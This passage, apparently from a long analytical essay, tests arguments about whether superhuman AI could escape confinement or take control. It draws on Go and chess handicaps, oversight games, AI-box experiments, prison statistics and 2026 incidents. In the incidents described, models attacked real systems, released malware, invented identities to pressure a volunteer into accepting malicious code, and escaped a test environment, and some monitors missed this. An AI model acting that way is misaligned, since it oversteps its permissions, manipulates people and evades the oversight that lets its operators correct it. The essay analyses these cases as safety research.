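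KataGo's play was superhuman on average but not in the worst case. Greater ability helped, as the adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 72% when KataGo looked further ahead, but it helped far less than one would expect from KataGo's results against people.

Later attempts to repair the weakness have largely failed. Wang and colleagues found that it survived in versions of KataGo whose training included games against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defences failed even against the kind of attack the defenders expected.

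This result is bad news if the AI is the safeguard, as when a company uses one AI to watch another, because an adversary will look for the worst case and may find it with far less skill than the safeguard has. If the AI is the one trying to escape, the result is mildly reassuring, since even a superhuman AI may have blind spots that a weaker guard can exploit. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spots by practising against a frozen copy of it for an enormous number of games. A guard who has to find them during the escape is much worse off, and the AI, unlike a Go player, can often choose when to act and avoid what it does badly.

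### What today's models are better at

Today's leading models can do far more than play one game, but their abilities are also uneven. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work, graded by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, so someone who knew only the index would not have expected such a large gap on these tasks.

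*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier round in October. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In general, the AIs did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgement.

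These standards are high, and most people would fail the test too. An adversary may not need to meet them, since a hacker can break in with ugly code, while an Epoch employee has to redo an ugly chart. But an AI that mistakes its own error for a discovery could ruin an escape attempt as easily as an experiment.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace the single scale with 18. They rate test questions on each, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and the ability to model other minds. A model's ability on a scale is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. This is much like "ability" in the invented formula for breaches, except that each model now has 18 abilities. In principle, one could answer Kelly in his own terms by rating a prison break on the same scales and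 checking whether a given model is ahead on all those that matter.

Coarser comparisons give similar results. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, a record at the time, but 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it "bad at software engineering".

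The same numbers are also evidence against Kelly's view, because they are so close together. GPT-6 Astra is six points better at mathematics than at software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's overall index in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and by 11 November its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 174 (Bogaart and colleagues, in a later issue). If a point means about the same on each index, the six-point gap within one model is smaller than the eight-point gain from one version to the next. A model that is among the best at mathematics is also among the best at programming, which isn't what we would expect if designers had to give up some of one ability to gain another. Human abilities mostly go together too, as *There are no free lunches* points out, and savants who are brilliant at one thing and helpless at the rest are rare.

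Gaps between AI and people have also tended to close soon after someone measures them. In six months, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard that a paying client would accept. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about six times as many, though the model still fails at about five projects in six.

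ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, was meant to test the ability to work out a new situation from scratch, which people do easily and AI did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. In it, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Other gaps remain wide. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, finds that Fable 5.2 is often as good as a human expert but still well behind in places. These gaps are harder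 to describe than before because they no longer come from simple errors.

Given this record, it would be rash to rest an argument for safety on any particular thing that AI can't yet do. Any such weakness is probably temporary, and Kelly's prediction that no single system will do everything better than we do looks less likely than it did in 2017. But the gaps that closed so fast were ones that benchmarks measured, so developers could see their scores and work on them. KataGo's weakness didn't show in its results against people. It was found only when somebody built an opponent to search for it, and it has been much harder to remove.

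## How far does greater ability make up for a weaker position?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can't guess what moves Garry Kasparov will make against an ordinary grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport doesn't know which turns they will take, but he knows where they will end up. In many arguments about superhuman AI, people likewise predict that it would win without saying how.

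Both predictions depend on the starting position as well as on ability. The friend has to know the city, as Yudkowsky points out, and presumably have enough petrol. Kasparov begins with the same pieces as his opponent. An AI might begin with far fewer resources than its human adversaries, who own the buildings it runs in. Chess is convenient for testing how much that matters, because players can start games with pieces missing and count the results.

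### A rating lead on an even board

Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when he loses, by more if the result was unexpected. A master has about 2200 points, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record with 2882. The difference d between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as one and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

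Under the Elo system, players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50%. A player with a 400-point lead can expect 91%, and one with an 800-point lead can expect 99%. The invented formula for breaches follows the same curve, with one unit of "ability" equal to about 174 Elo points. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of 3700, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, so it should score about 99% against Carlsen at his best.

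The formula ignores the position because rated games start even. Arguments about AI sometimes make the same assumption without defending it. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post, argues that an AI would take control if it were only "slightly more consistently better at most things than us". Its example is a computer game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, so a gain of 12,000 points turns even odds into 6,561 to 1.

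Eight steps is not a small lead, but small leads can also add up. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of 1,001 small, independent contests, and whoever finishes with more wins takes control. The AI's chance of taking control is 99.9%. If it starts 150 wins behind, its chance falls to about 6%, even though its ability is unchanged.

### Superhuman engines with missing pieces

Chess players have long evened out games by removing some of the stronger side's pieces. We can treat this handicap as subtracting h rating points from the stronger side's lead, so that d − h replaces d in the formula. The game is even when h equals d. To measure h for a knight, we find a human who scores evenly against an engine that starts without one, and subtract the human's rating from the engine's.

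In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, played Stockfish 14 with several handicaps. On an even board, titotal calculates, the chance of winning was one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, they split four games. Removing a rook helped much less, and titotal lost about 20 games in a row before the first draw, then played some 30 more before the first win. The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had argued that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent," comparing humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster.

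The result refutes Miles's rule as a general one, but Stockfish is a poor example of what a superhuman player can do when it starts at a disadvantage. Commenters in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong discussion of the experiment, explain that Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will play the best replies, so it defends when it should be setting traps. Other programmers have trained versions of a rival engine, Leela, to play with pieces missing. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run these versions, estimated that in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, a player rated 2400 should beat the version without a queen and a player rated 2300 should lose to it. The break-even point is therefore more than a thousand points above titotal's rating, although part of that gap comes from the short time limit.

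Most games against these versions are played online, and the online statistics probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning move on to a harder handicap, and that many copy the engine's fast pace and play worse as a result. A stricter test was held in Jerusalem in November 2025, with cash prizes to motivate the players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine gave up a rook in 31 games against players rated from 1900 to 2463. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once.

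The engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, a score of 71%. That corresponds to an Elo lead of 155 points over its opponents, whose ratings averaged 2166, so the engine without its rook performed at 2321. A player would probably need a rating nearer 2400 to score evenly against it, because many of the opponents were teenagers whose ratings lagged behind their strength. In each of the engine's five losses, its opponent played with at least 97% accuracy, as judged by Stockfish.

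The next table gives rough values for each handicap, based on such results. The last column assumes that the engine would be rated 3600 with all its pieces, a little below Stockfish's rating.

| Engine plays without | Pace of the game | Human who would break even | Rough value of the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical (an hour or more each) | 2600 | 1,000 points |
| Rook | Classical | 2400 | 1,200 points |
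| Rook | Blitz | 2900 | 700 points |
| Queen, but the human gives up a knight | Blitz | 2600 | 1,000 points |
| Queen (March 2025) | Blitz | 2350 | 1,250 points |

These values could be off by a few hundred points, because engines and people are rated in separate pools of games. But Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, also estimates that a knight is worth about a thousand points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. A player with a thousand-point lead normally scores 99.7%, and playing without a knight cancels that advantage.

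The side with more pieces can also lose. In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. In an ordinary game, a player who lost a queen that way would normally resign. According to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

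### What changes the value of a handicap

Thinking time makes a large difference. At blitz, the engine without a rook performed at 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, nearly 600 points better than in Jerusalem. At an even faster pace, the version without a knight won 178 of about 180 games and drew two. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, which reports this result, explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. The former US champion Joel Benjamin had an hour a game, plus 30 seconds a move, when he played a later version in January 2025. He won the match, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records an even score in the games where the engine lacked its king's knight. People with a strong position against an AI would presumably also do better if they could slow the contest down.

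An engine can also get better at playing from a weaker position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster David Navara beat the first knight-odds version 7 to 3 in March 2024. By December its successor had a network trained specially for handicap games, and it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, 9½ to 4½.

The handicap's value also depends on the human's skill. Kaufman, who is rated about 2400, breaks even against students rated about 1800 when he starts without a knight, so the knight is worth about 600 rating points at that level. For an average eight-year-old, he estimates it is worth perhaps 50 points, because weak players soon blunder a piece back. People need some ability to profit from a better position. If AI outmatched human institutions as badly as Leela outmatches an eight-year-old, even a large material advantage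 might help those institutions very little.

### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Both chess players see the whole board, know all the rules and take turns. Neither can recruit the opponent's pieces, or gain new ones except by promoting a pawn. An AI in conflict with people could hide, earn money, recruit allies or discover a technology unknown to anyone else, and it could act many times before they responded. titotal accepts that these differences favour the more intelligent side. A reader of the experiment adds that a superintelligence wouldn't let people find out about the contest until it was sure of winning, in which case people would never get to use much of their advantage.

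On the other hand, people's starting advantage could be far bigger than a queen. They might have every army in the world on their side while the AI still depended on them for electricity. As titotal puts it, it is "hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". In some contests, extra intelligence also stops helping at some point. For example, two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe. The handicap games show that a better position can outweigh superhuman ability, but we can't use them to measure how much of an advantage a locked server room would give people.

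*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies games that resemble the real task more closely. In each game, one AI model, the guard, tries to catch or stop another that is usually more capable. The researchers took each model's general Elo rating from a public ranking of chatbots and separately rated how well it played each role. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability.

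From these lines they calculated how often the guard would succeed against a model 400 points stronger. The guard can work through a chain, overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees a stronger one, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

| Game | The weaker side's task | Success when 400 points behind | Whom extra ability helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The judge, but hardly the debaters |
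| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group | 13.5% | Both sides, the group more |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Both sides, the attacker more |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | The guard, but hardly the escaping AI |

The Elo formula gives a player rated 400 points below their opponent an expected score of 9% when neither side starts with an advantage. In three of the games, the weaker side's chances are close to that. This may be a coincidence, because one point of general ability need not equal one rating point in a particular game. In Debate, the weaker side has a slightly better than even chance of winning.

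Extra ability hardly helps the stronger side in either Debate or Wargames. If the fitted lines are right, the difference between 52% and 9% must come mainly from the rules and the starting positions, not from the stronger model's cleverness. Someone who heard only that a stronger AI usually escapes its guard in Wargames would naturally but wrongly credit its intelligence.

Language models from early 2025 played these games against each other, and in Wargames a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. They also calculate that the success rates fall further as the gap widens.

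### Can numbers replace superior ability?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, another post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity if they worked together to do it. By defeat, he means that the AIs would kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

His estimate of their numbers relies on training an AI taking far more computing than running it. He assumes that the first AI able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer takes 10^30 operations to train, and that each copy takes 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for one year. That many copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by over 100 to 1. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, until there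 were billions of them.

Karnofsky compares human-level AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He argues that if we would worry about those humans, we should worry about the AIs. And if human-level AIs could defeat us, then a fortiori superhuman ones could too.

The source case in this argument is imaginary, unlike El Chapo running a cartel from prison. Nobody has fought another planet over the internet, so readers have to judge for themselves how the war would go. The number of copies is also only as reliable as the two assumptions behind it. If each copy took 100 times as much computing to run, there would be about three million of them. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that such large numbers are critical to it. Without them, the argument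 needs another reason why AIs with only human ability would win.

Coordination is the ability most likely to make up for a weaker position. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that Karnofsky assumes AIs can coordinate fluidly, perhaps superhumanly, across their whole population. He states this premise openly, but his argument depends heavily on it. Several hundred million skilled people already use the internet, and they don't bring down civilisation, mainly because they have no common plan to do so. Copies of one model might agree more easily than people do, but that depends on how AIs turn out and needs its own evidence.

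The step from human-level to superhuman AI also requires that the number of copies not fall too far. A more able model may cost more to run, so there could be fewer copies of it than of the human-level model. Karnofsky mentions that developers might run fewer copies of a larger model, but expects their total output to be at least as high. If he is right, the step is sound. He also suitably limits his conclusion to the claim that AIs could win if they tried, and leaves for later posts whether they would try.

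The threshold is harder to settle. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, but the AIs would run on computers that we own and could unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make the AIs' task harder, but he expects a large population of them to find some hardware beyond our reach, for example with the help of human allies.

### How many people does AI need?

Even AIs that were safe from being unplugged would need people to repair the power lines and make new chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate when that could change. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep growing their own population after every human had died. That would require machines to run the mines, factories and power stations. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people.

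Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Six years ago he reported on sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well and to be ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't spread that widely. He doubts that humanoid robots will soon match human hands, or the human body's ability to heal and to work for decades. Cotra suspects the main problem is the robots' "brains" rather than their bodies, in which case better AI would solve much of it.

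Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies are short of chips, so they have good reason to train AI on these jobs. She also expects AIs to get better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

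If AI needs tens of millions of workers, that is a strong reason to doubt that today's systems could kill everyone and carry on without us. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could take control, because rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes the people wouldn't put up with it.

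People could use their labour as leverage only by withholding it together, and they would first have to know that an AI was relying on it. An engineer who believes she works for an ordinary electricity company will keep the power on. So this reply to Karnofsky depends on humans coordinating, much as his argument depends on AIs coordinating.

AI's dependence on people is a handicap that can shrink during the contest, unlike a missing rook in chess. Clark treats AI's progress towards self-sufficiency as a measure of how much bargaining power humans are losing. Cotra wants someone to work out how many people AI depends on and track the number. She says that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

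## If people escape confinement, can a superhuman AI be confined?

One proposal for keeping a dangerous AI harmless is to seal it inside a computer where it can only talk to its makers. By 2002 Yudkowsky had heard this proposal many times. He thought a "transhuman" AI, one beyond human ability, would convince its makers to let it out. When people told him they could always say no, he offered to play the AI himself, against people who couldn't imagine giving in. These AI-box experiments rest on the a fortiori argument that if a person can talk his way out of the box, so can something better at talking.

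### Five games with a human in the box

Under the rules on Yudkowsky's website, a gatekeeper and someone playing the AI talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins a small sum by not releasing the AI. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it. The gatekeeper may be stubborn or illogical, and may even break character, but must keep talking.

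Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first of these and lost the other two, then stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

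Hardly anyone knows what he said to the gatekeepers, because the rules forbid both players to reveal more than the outcome. He feared that people who read a transcript would think they could have resisted that argument, and conclude that they could resist any argument. The only hint he has given is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI in 2013, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage had lost as the AI earlier that year, lost two more games a few weeks later, and considered wins for the AI "the exception rather than the norm". datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper who had thought it was impossible to lose but gave in to a housemate after about four hours.

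If the players are telling the truth, some people who were sure they could not be persuaded were wrong. This modest form of the source claim is enough to refute "no one could ever persuade me" as a general defence. But the games don't give a useful estimate of how often gatekeepers release the AI. Three of Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers did, and even if the five had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, and dull victories for the gatekeeper probably go unreported. One reader of datawitch's post mentioned that they had "predictably" won as gatekeeper and hadn't written it up.

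The secrecy makes the cause harder to check. The AI player's skill may have made the difference, or the gatekeeper may not have cared enough, since releasing a human player in a chat room has no real consequences. Some readers suspect that gatekeepers gave in to make people take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky won less often when the stakes rose, which fits the idea that gatekeepers try harder when it matters, but three games are far too few to show that.

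The ranking is plausible if the AI is superhuman at persuasion, but that needs its own evidence. The fixed threshold is the main difficulty, because the game's rules let the gatekeeper open the box alone and provide no colleagues to consult. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, no longer stood by the decision after "a fair bit of thought", so a compulsory delay might have changed the result.

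A laboratory could use a delay and also require several people to agree. Suppose each of five gatekeepers has a 60% chance of giving in, independently of the others. The AI gets out 8% of the time if all five have to agree, and 99% of the time if any one of them can open the box alone. Real colleagues would not decide independently, because the first to be convinced would argue the AI's case to the rest. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but said he didn't have the time.

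The rules also limit the AI player. It has hours rather than years, and it can't win by handing over a useful-looking blueprint that hides something harmful, or by getting help from someone else, such as a night janitor with a phone. So the results could understate the danger as easily as overstate it. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are a good reason not to give one confident person sole power to release an AI, but they don't show how trained staff would do, or what would happen if release required more than one person.

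### How often do prisoners get out?

Another reader of datawitch's post asked whether prisoners and guards don't play this game "a million times a day", with the prisoners nearly always losing. Official figures largely support this. HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded the following cases in the year to March 2026:

| How the prisoner got out | Cases | What the prisoner had to overcome |
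|---|---|---|
| Escape from inside a closed prison | 0 | The secure perimeter |
| Escape from an escort, for example at a court or hospital | 14 | The escorting staff |
| Walking out of an open prison | 78 | No physical barrier |
| Not coming back from temporary release | 51 | Nothing |
| Release by mistake | 192 | Nothing |

Only 14 of these 335 prisoners had to get past anyone. Staff released nearly 14 times as many by mistake, for example by miscalculating a sentence or misplacing a warrant. Escapes from inside closed prisons have not exceeded four in any year since 2005. Prisoners in Category A, the highest security class, have escaped twice in 29 years, including escapes from escorts.

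Canadian figures show a similar pattern by security level. *Escapes from Federal Custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* (McKendy, Biro and colleagues, 2023) covers all 56 escapes from federal institutions over four years. Fifty were from minimum security, three from medium and three from maximum. In the United States, Arkansas Online reported in 2021 that a recent series of federal escapes were all from minimum-security camps, some of which had no fence. A former prison case manager told the paper that "anybody can escape from any camp any minute of any day".

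Most of these escapes didn't take much skill. The Canadian prisoners usually walked away, often without a plan and soon after bad news, such as a refused transfer or a death in the family. In 45% of cases, officials had placed the prisoner at a lower security level than the risk assessment recommended. A few escapes involved preparation, such as arranging a getaway driver or leaving a dummy behind to fool the guards. These are better evidence about a cleverer adversary, because an ordinary prisoner might not have managed them. Guzmán's bribes are instead evidence of what money and inside help can do.

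"We cannot even confine humans" is false as a general claim. Wealthy countries confine people very reliably when they try to, and most of their failures come from clerical errors or from choosing light security, as in open prisons. An AI held under similarly light security could escape without being clever.

The record doesn't show that we could confine a superhuman AI either, because the AI may be able to get past safeguards that have held every human prisoner.

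Prisons also appear to stop messages less reliably than they stop escapes. In the same year, HMPPS recorded 11,916 finds of mobile phones in prisons and 26,630 finds of drugs, while nobody broke out through a prison's perimeter. Luciano and Guzmán did their damage from prison by getting word to people outside. An AI acts on the world entirely through signals, so controlling a prisoner's communications is the closest parallel to confining an AI. Said's version of the argument, which concerns orders sent from a cell, holds up against the sources much better than the version about escapes.

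### How an AI differs from a prisoner

An escaped prisoner is missing from the cell, but an AI that copied itself to another computer could leave the original running, so checking that it was still there would not reveal the escape. Police can also recapture prisoners. Half of the Canadian escapees were at large for two and a half days or less, and only two were still missing when McKendy and colleagues wrote. A copy of an AI on machines outside its developers' control could make more copies, so recovering one might achieve little. A prison service can tolerate a few escapes a year, but an AI developer might not be able to tolerate even one, and its adversary can try many times.

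Copying helps the guards as well. They can put the same AI in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. They can also pause it between steps and examine its internal activity, which no prison officer can do to an inmate. Anthropic has done both with its own models. The repeated trials were more informative than the examinations of internal activity, which produced only weak evidence about what the models believed.

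The third difference is that an AI is useful only if somebody uses its output, whereas a prison does its job even if the prisoner does nothing. The AI's owners will want to read its answers and run the programs it writes, and every such use is a possible way out, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. Prison services face a milder version of this trade-off. England and Wales granted temporary release 404,005 times in the year to March 2026, partly because it helps prisoners resettle, and accepted that a few would not come back.

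### A proof that also covers stupid programs

Some people think mathematics has already shown that a superhuman AI can't be confined. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that containment is impossible in principle. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

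The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose we had a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it would always finish, and it would correctly answer whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, because it then reaches the harmful step. If T never stops, it harms nobody.
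4. So by asking the harm-checker about the new program, we could find out whether T stops.
5. We could do this for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So there can be no perfect harm-checker.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, and the new program in step 2 can be just a few simple lines. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could imitate any other computer. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can do the same, and they quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. If being able to run any program made something impossible to confine, laptops and people would be impossible to confine too.

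This isn't an a-fortiori argument, because it has no scale on which a superhuman AI ranks above weaker programs. The theorem applies equally to both, and we do manage to confine many weaker programs.

The theorem also leaves open whether we can confine a particular system. No single method works for every program, but a method may still work for that system. Programmers already prove that some software is safe, for example in train scheduling, by writing it in a restricted form that makes the proof possible. A checker may also return "don't know", and we can block any program that gets this result. This would block some harmless programs but would never let a harmful one through.

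Alfonseca and colleagues rule out this solution by definition. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. A sealed box that lets nothing out fails the second condition, however safe it is. They have proved that a perfect filter, one that never makes a mistake in either direction, is impossible. They reply that restricted programs would be too limited to help with epidemics or climate change. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't measure how much usefulness we would have to give up.

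Alfonseca and colleagues make one a-fortiori argument, based on "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before stopping among all programs with the same number of internal states. In 2016 mathematicians had identified the winners only for programs with up to four states. Since a superintelligence would have vastly more, Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that checking one for harm would be harder still. But the number of states is a poor measure of how hard a program is to check. A program with a million states that prints a fixed message and stops is easier to check than some five-state programs. An online collaboration also settled the five-state case in 2024, which shows that one instance of a problem can be solved even when the problem has no general solution.

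### The models that reached real systems in 2026

Until 2026, people who argued about AI confinement had no real cases of AI systems to cite and had to rely on prisoners, chat games and theorems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

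As evidence about escape, these incidents resemble the unlocked gate, because a much weaker model could have used the same open connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, and notes that the models did not need to "hack out" of anything. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models then used basic techniques to get into the outside systems, and the two organisations that the company had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

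Ability mattered more once the models were online. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, got past a series of obstacles to release malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems. A model too weak to do that would have been fairly harmless with the same connection. Since the models needed almost no ability to escape but did need it to do damage, an a-fortiori argument from these incidents is sounder about damage than about escape.

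Human error doesn't explain why the models kept going. In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise treats the incidents as a problem with the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. By the time that article appeared, Anthropic had withdrawn its July assessment. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original episode, with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and biased towards whatever let it finish the task.

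Willingness to do harm is separate from ability. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models may have been more suspicious of the simulation, so the real gap is uncertain. Still, if we rank AIs only by ability, we can infer at most what a more capable one could do, not how often it would try.

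The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in a test where it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. The institute states that this was "not a case of a model escaping". It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

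In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. This was an AI-box game with a real AI and real stakes, and the volunteer was the gatekeeper. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

OpenAI's case is the only one of the three in which models broke through a barrier that was supposed to be closed. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An intruder of ordinary ability would probably not have found that flaw, so skill mattered here, as it did in the few well-planned prison escapes.

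Neglect also contributed, and a prison that ignored warnings might lose even a fairly ordinary prisoner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Another team had seen agents going online without permission a month earlier.

This is a better source case than El Chapo, because the adversary is an AI and the safeguard is the kind a more capable AI would face. Under the *dayo* limit, it shows only that a more skilled system could have escaped the same environment under the same supervision. AI companies have since changed their defences. Anthropic, for example, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or leave the test environment before they run.

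Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, who had to keep listening to the AI, a real guard can ignore its arguments and watch its actions.

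## If people can be talked into things, could a superhuman AI talk anyone into anything?

A guard can refuse to listen to an AI, but people who use one for work or advice have to read what it writes. Human precedents give reason to worry about this. Cult leaders have talked followers into giving up their families, fraudsters have talked strangers out of their savings, and demagogues have won over crowds. The argument is that if people can do this, a superhuman persuader could talk anyone into anything. Hinton's remark about the Capitol and the example of dictators in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* are milder versions of this argument.

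In the prison argument, the threshold depended on the building, but in persuasion it depends on the listener and the request. Someone who would lend a stranger £10 after hearing a sad story probably wouldn't lend £10,000, and another listener might lend nothing. So each success shows only that a persuader had enough skill for one listener and one request. Talking anyone into anything would require enough skill for the most stubborn listener and the most outrageous request, and no human persuader has come close to that.

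### How often do human persuaders succeed?

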